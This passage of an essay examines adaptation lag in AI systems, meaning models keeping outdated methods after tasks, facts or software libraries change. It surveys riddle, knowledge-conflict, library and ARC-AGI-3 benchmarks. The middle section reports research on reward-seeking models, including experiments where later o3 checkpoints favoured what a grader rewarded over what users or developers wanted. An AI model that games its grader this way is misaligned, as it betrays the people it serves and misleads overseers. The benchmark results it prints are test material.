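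Suppose a model gives eight answers to each question. A method it uses in 10 percent of its answers will appear at least once for 57 percent of questions. If training has reduced the method's share of answers to 0.1 percent, it will appear for only about one question in 125. If the task then changes so that this method is the best one, training will seldom have an example of it to reward, and the model will be in much the same position as a firm in a competency trap.

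*Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (2024) simulated the evolution of learners with different tendencies to repeat their choices regardless of results. In stable settings, repetition was an advantage only if the task was easy and rich in rewards, or if the learners had a long time to learn. Selection favoured a tendency to switch in settings that changed often.

### Whether varied training reduces lag

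If changing conditions favour learners that switch, developers might reduce lag by varying training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments.

Suppose a developer can run 10,000 training steps. If all the steps go to one kind of task, a trick that works only on that kind gets 10,000 steps of practice. If the developer divides them equally among 100 kinds of task, each such trick gets only 100. A general method still gets 10,000, provided it works on every kind of task and practice on one carries over fully to the others.

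Varied training should therefore reduce lag if the general method is something like finding out what a task requires before starting it. A model that checks where the coin is will cope when someone moves it, unlike one that has learned to run right. A model with varied training should also be less easily misled by a task that looks familiar, because it has met similar-looking tasks that called for different responses.

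The training has to vary the feature that will later change, though. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels that differed in almost every way but always had the coin in the same place. The agent learned to handle the other differences, but not a coin in a new place. Developers who do not expect a particular change may leave it out of training.

The general method may also be one that developers don't want. A model could learn to reason about what will earn a high score and then do that, whatever the task. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests that such a goal might win out because training reinforces widely applicable patterns of thought in more circumstances. *Physics of RL*, a post on LessWrong, puts a similar argument into a toy model. If a fraction *p* of a model's attempts involve reasoning about reward, its expected reward on a task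 is

*p* × (average reward with such reasoning) + (1 − *p*) × (average reward without it).

If this reasoning gives the model an advantage at first and carries over well to new tasks, while local skills hardly carry over at all, then enough variety makes the reasoning dominant even if it was initially very rare. The rarer it was, the more variety this takes. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that every attempt either involves such reasoning or does not.

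A reward-seeking model would show little lag during training, since it would adjust quickly to any change in the scoring. After release there is usually no score, so it would have to guess what a grader would want based on its training. It might then adapt its methods flexibly but still rely on a picture of the grader that was years out of date.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether reinforcement learning creates reward-seekers. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training and taught each that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers favored another. Later versions chose the behavior the grader favored more often. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat this with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and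 did not find the effect. Both experiments compared amounts of training, so neither tests whether the variety of training tasks matters. A better test would give two copies of a model the same amount of training but make one copy's tasks more varied.

A company with many businesses is only partly comparable to an AI system with varied training, because its divisions usually have different staff. What Kodak's copier salespeople learned about renting machines did little for its film business, whereas a network's practice on one task can change weights that it uses for every other task. Canon and Nikon did carry their knowledge of optics from other products into aligners, but that was a specific skill that happened to suit the new machine, not a general ability to change.

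King and Tucci found no sign of such a general ability in drive makers that had changed disk size before. But they followed firms through only three changes, far too few to resemble training on thousands of tasks. A drive maker that failed badly with one size also might not survive to try the next, whereas a network can fail at a task many times and keep learning.

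## Tests of language models when facts, tools or rules have changed

Researchers seldom know exactly what a released language model was trained on, as they do with an agent they train from scratch. They therefore change something the model has almost certainly learned, such as a famous riddle or a popular software library. If the model then makes a mistake, they have to work out why. It may have failed to detect the change, or detected it and still acted the old way. It may also lack the skill that the new task needs, in which case the error is not due to lag.

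### Riddles without the trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles and gave both versions to nine models, ten times each, asking for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. One old riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and ride out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which is simply three days after he arrives.

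On average, the models solved 84.9 percent of the genuine riddles but only 50.7 percent of the altered ones. A hundred people with no time limit did better on the altered riddles than on the genuine ones. The table shows results for five of the models and the share of genuine riddles that each could complete almost word for word when given the first 40 percent of the text.

| | Riddles completed from memory | Genuine riddles solved | Altered riddles solved |
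|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| People | – | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models probably did not fail for lack of skill, since any of them can add three days to Friday. In 90.8 percent of their wrong answers to altered riddles, they had looked for a trick. The word "Monday" in this question gives them the evidence that it has none. Still, Fascendini and colleagues acknowledge that looking for a trick could be defended as sound statistics, because questions that look like riddles nearly always have one.

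A one-sentence explanation reveals little about whether the models overlooked "Monday" or read it and answered from habit. The models answered without extended reasoning, so the scores reflect quick answers. Memory alone did not determine the scores, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized the same number of riddles, but Gemini solved more than twice as many of the altered ones. Newer models have since replaced both.

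*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a way to check whether a model fails a puzzle because it lacks the skill to solve it. The researchers made 97 well-known puzzles trivial while keeping most of the text, then had a model rewrite each trivial version in a new setting with the same logic and answer. A model that fails the familiar-looking version but solves the rewritten one has the skill, so the familiar text must have misled it. All the tested models did much better on the original puzzles than on the trivial ones, and some wrong solutions nearly matched the original solution. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *PHANTOM RECALL*, which used 149 altered versions of 25 logic puzzles. Eleven models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered ones.

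These results support the prediction that lag is worse when a changed task still looks familiar, at least for models up to early 2026.

Models' errors on medical questions come closer to matching the prediction that a system with an outdated method will blame the usual cause. *MedEinst* (2026) tests whether models stick to an expected diagnosis when a case has been altered so that the diagnosis no longer fits. It sorts reasoning models' errors into three kinds: missing the key evidence ("blindness"), reasoning too little ("underthinking"), and arguing back to the expected diagnosis ("overthinking"). Overthinking resembles the way Kasper's engineers blamed their customers' processing.

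Starting with the common diagnosis is good medical practice, but keeping it when a finding points to a different one is a mistake. *MedEinst* reports that reasoning models still make this mistake, which partly supports the prediction. A full test would also need a model that had never learned to expect the common diagnosis.

### Documents that contradict what a model learned

Developers often give a model recent documents to make up for old training data, but the documents should not always override what the model learned in training. Suppose a model's memory is correct for 80 percent of facts that tend to change, such as who runs a company, and documents are correct 95 percent of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that one of them is correct whenever they disagree. The odds in favour of the document are then 0.2 × 0.95 to 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.19 to 0.04, so the document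 is correct in about 83 percent of disagreements. For facts that never change, memory might be correct 99.5 percent of the time, and the document would be correct in only about 9 percent of disagreements.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that, in tests with a 2024 dataset called DynamicQA, altered documents changed language models' answers more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change regularly. A model that behaves this way is hardest to correct on the facts it most needs to update. A sensible reader would accept a correction about a company's chief executive more readily than one about the capital of France, because chief executives change more often.

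*MillStone* (2025) summarizes a larger test from 2024, ConflictBank, which has 533,000 pairs of claims and evidence. Models readily accepted outside evidence but preferred evidence that agreed with what they had learned. Plausible contradictions close to what the model had learned caused more confusion than plain factual errors, which again fits the prediction about familiar-looking changes. Larger models were more susceptible to such conflicts than smaller ones in the same family.

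Researchers can study a conflict with a model's memory only if the model knew the original answer. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) therefore asks each of five models every question five times without a document, and keeps only the questions that the model can answer. This step matters because one of the datasets took its "remembered" answers from GPT-4, and newer models may remember something else. However, many of the documents in this test are false, and a model is right to ignore those. A test of adaptation lag needs documents that are true and newer than the model's memory.

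A model can also store both the old fact and the new one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tests four models that anyone can download on questions about who holds a position. In some cases the researchers could get a model to produce the newer name, but it still favored the outdated one. Starting the prompt with a date produced the newer name in 61 to 81 percent of these cases, and changing the activity in a single layer of the network switched the answer in 72 to 85 percent.

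The models had the newer name, so missing knowledge can't explain these errors. This supports the prediction that a system can describe a change correctly and still act the old way. But the experiment covers only one kind of fact, and it lacks a comparison with models that never learned the old name.

Adding the date to a prompt acts as a mild warning, and it succeeded at least as often as Luchins's "Don't be blind" did with people. But the researchers already knew which answers were out of date. Their automatic detector for such answers did little better than chance on subjects it wasn't trained on. A developer could add the date to every prompt, but these results don't show whether that would make correct answers wrong.

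### Software libraries that have changed

Programmers rely on libraries of ready-made functions, which maintainers often rename or remove. Libraries are useful for studying adaptation lag because researchers can run a model's code to see whether it works.

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 changes to Python libraries made after December 2023, when the training data of most widely used models ended. They asked 11 models to write a short example using each changed function. Every prompt described the change, so no model could fail because it hadn't been told. For instance, one prompt explained that the SciPy library had removed its histogram function and that programmers should use NumPy's instead.

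With only this short description, about 75 percent of the examples at least partly adopted the change, and about 43 percent of those ran, or roughly a third of all the examples. When the prompt also included the function's full documentation, the share that ran rose to 66 percent.

Asking the models to reason first or to check their code raised the share of code that ran by about another 11 percentage points, and checking helped more than reasoning. For removed functions, the checking instructions gave the model a second, more specific warning by telling it to make sure that the old function did not appear in its code.

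Reliance on old versions explains only some of the failures. Among examples that did not adopt the change, 42 percent left out the new function and 16 percent used the old one. If the second figure also holds for prompts without documentation, models clearly fell back on the old function in about 4 percent of all examples (0.25 × 0.16). Most of the code that adopted the change but failed to run used the new function incorrectly, often with the wrong parameters. That looks more like a lack of skill, although some of the wrong parameters may have come from the old version. Also, 97 of the 270 changes were entirely new functions, with no earlier version to fall back on.

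The models included CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, which are far behind the coding models of late 2026, so their success rates are a poor guide to how well current models would do. The pattern of errors is more useful because it shows that a model can accept news of a change and still lack the skill to act on it, as GCA did.

Being able to look up a change may not be enough either. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) tests whether models can write code for a particular version of a library. In one of its examples, a coding assistant failed to find the right mathematical function for the version it was given, even though it could search the web. Ashik and colleagues report that the best models succeeded about half the time on this benchmark.

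*Generative Compilation* (2026) could help separate the causes of error. It includes 30 Rust programming tasks based on packages that had recently changed, and it gives the model feedback from a compiler while it writes. A compiler immediately rejects a call to a missing function, which is a clearer signal than Kasper's engineers ever had. Many coding agents get similar feedback by running their own code, so a test that allows only one attempt may make a model look more outdated than it would be in practice.

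*Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) tests the opposite adjustment with VersionExec, which requires models to write code for an *older* version of a library. Some functions in that version have different names or behave differently. A model that only preferred old functions should do well on this test, so a model that fails with both older and newer versions probably has trouble keeping the versions apart.

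### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 simple video games in which the player must work out the controls, the rules and the goal. Each turn shows a grid of coloured cells, and the player presses a key or clicks on a cell. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with how many people need. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026.

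ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains why two models from that spring scored only 0.43 and 0.18 percent. Both often noticed what a key did but could not turn this into a plan. They also mistook new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and CoinRun, and wasted actions testing those games' rules.

One of Opus 4.7's games looks like a small example of adaptation lag. It solved the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character, because the level was forgiving enough for this belief to work. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus 4.7 kept the false belief it had learned from success. It continued clicking on the targets to "fill" them after the clicks stopped working, and never recovered.

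Scores then rose quickly. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in a setup that, according to The Decoder, discarded the model's reasoning after every action. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC Prize's standard setup, which lets a model keep only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models that preserves earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several levels of reasoning effort.

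| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra gained more from keeping its earlier reasoning than from higher effort. With only its notes, it was much like a new salesperson who learns a rule but not the experience behind it. On the adapted setup at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 percent of levels.

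The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's November figures as quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not separate the two setups, lists 99.09 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

The best models can therefore learn unfamiliar rules during a task, even with their weights fixed. They also correct many of their own mistakes. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) examines 119 games that models won with added software for tasks such as memory and planning. The models accepted 593 false beliefs about the rules and later corrected 451, or 76 percent. People corrected 11 of 15, a similar share. But both figures come only from games that the player won, so they probably overstate how often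 players recover. The sample leaves out games in which a model kept a false belief and lost, as Opus 4.7 did.

Neither ARC-AGI-3 nor Ashik and colleagues' prompts test the prediction that extra effort helps less where an old method fails. Astra's scores on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup generally rose with effort, but nobody has sorted the games by whether an old method works in them. Ashik and colleagues' prompts show that extra reasoning and checking help with changed functions, but not whether they would help more with unchanged ones.

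### Replacing a rule that used to work

A player of ARC-AGI-3 is more like an entrant than an incumbent, because the designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. A perfect score shows that a model can learn a new game efficiently, but not that it would give up a rule that stopped working after a long period of success. Liu and colleagues recommend new tests that defy familiar expectations. They mention Mars, an earlier game environment that changes the terrain and the characters' behavior so that common sense misleads the player.

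Researchers could adapt ARC-AGI-3 to study this directly. After a model masters the first four levels of a game, the fifth would swap the functions of two keys. One version of the game would look the same as before, another would have new colours, and a third would announce the swap in a message. If the model wastes 30 actions when the game looks the same but only 5 in the other two versions, it probably failed to detect the change. If it still wastes 30 after the message, the researchers could start a fresh copy of the model on the fifth level. If the fresh copy does well, that would suggest that the first one detected the change but kept using the old controls. If the fresh copy also struggles, that would suggest a lack of skill.

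The same experiment could test whether long success makes change harder, by swapping the keys after two levels for some copies of the model and after six for others. The evidence on this prediction is mixed so far. In Fascendini and colleagues' study, for each standard deviation of better recall of a riddle, a model's odds of solving the original were 43 percent higher and its odds of solving the altered version were 24 percent lower. If recall reflects practice, this supports the prediction.

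The DynamicQA result suggests the opposite. Documents most easily overrode models' answers about facts that never change, even though the models had presumably met each of these facts in the same form every time, so their old answers had always been right. Neither study controlled how much practice the models had. The research on loss of plasticity did, but in networks whose weights were still changing.
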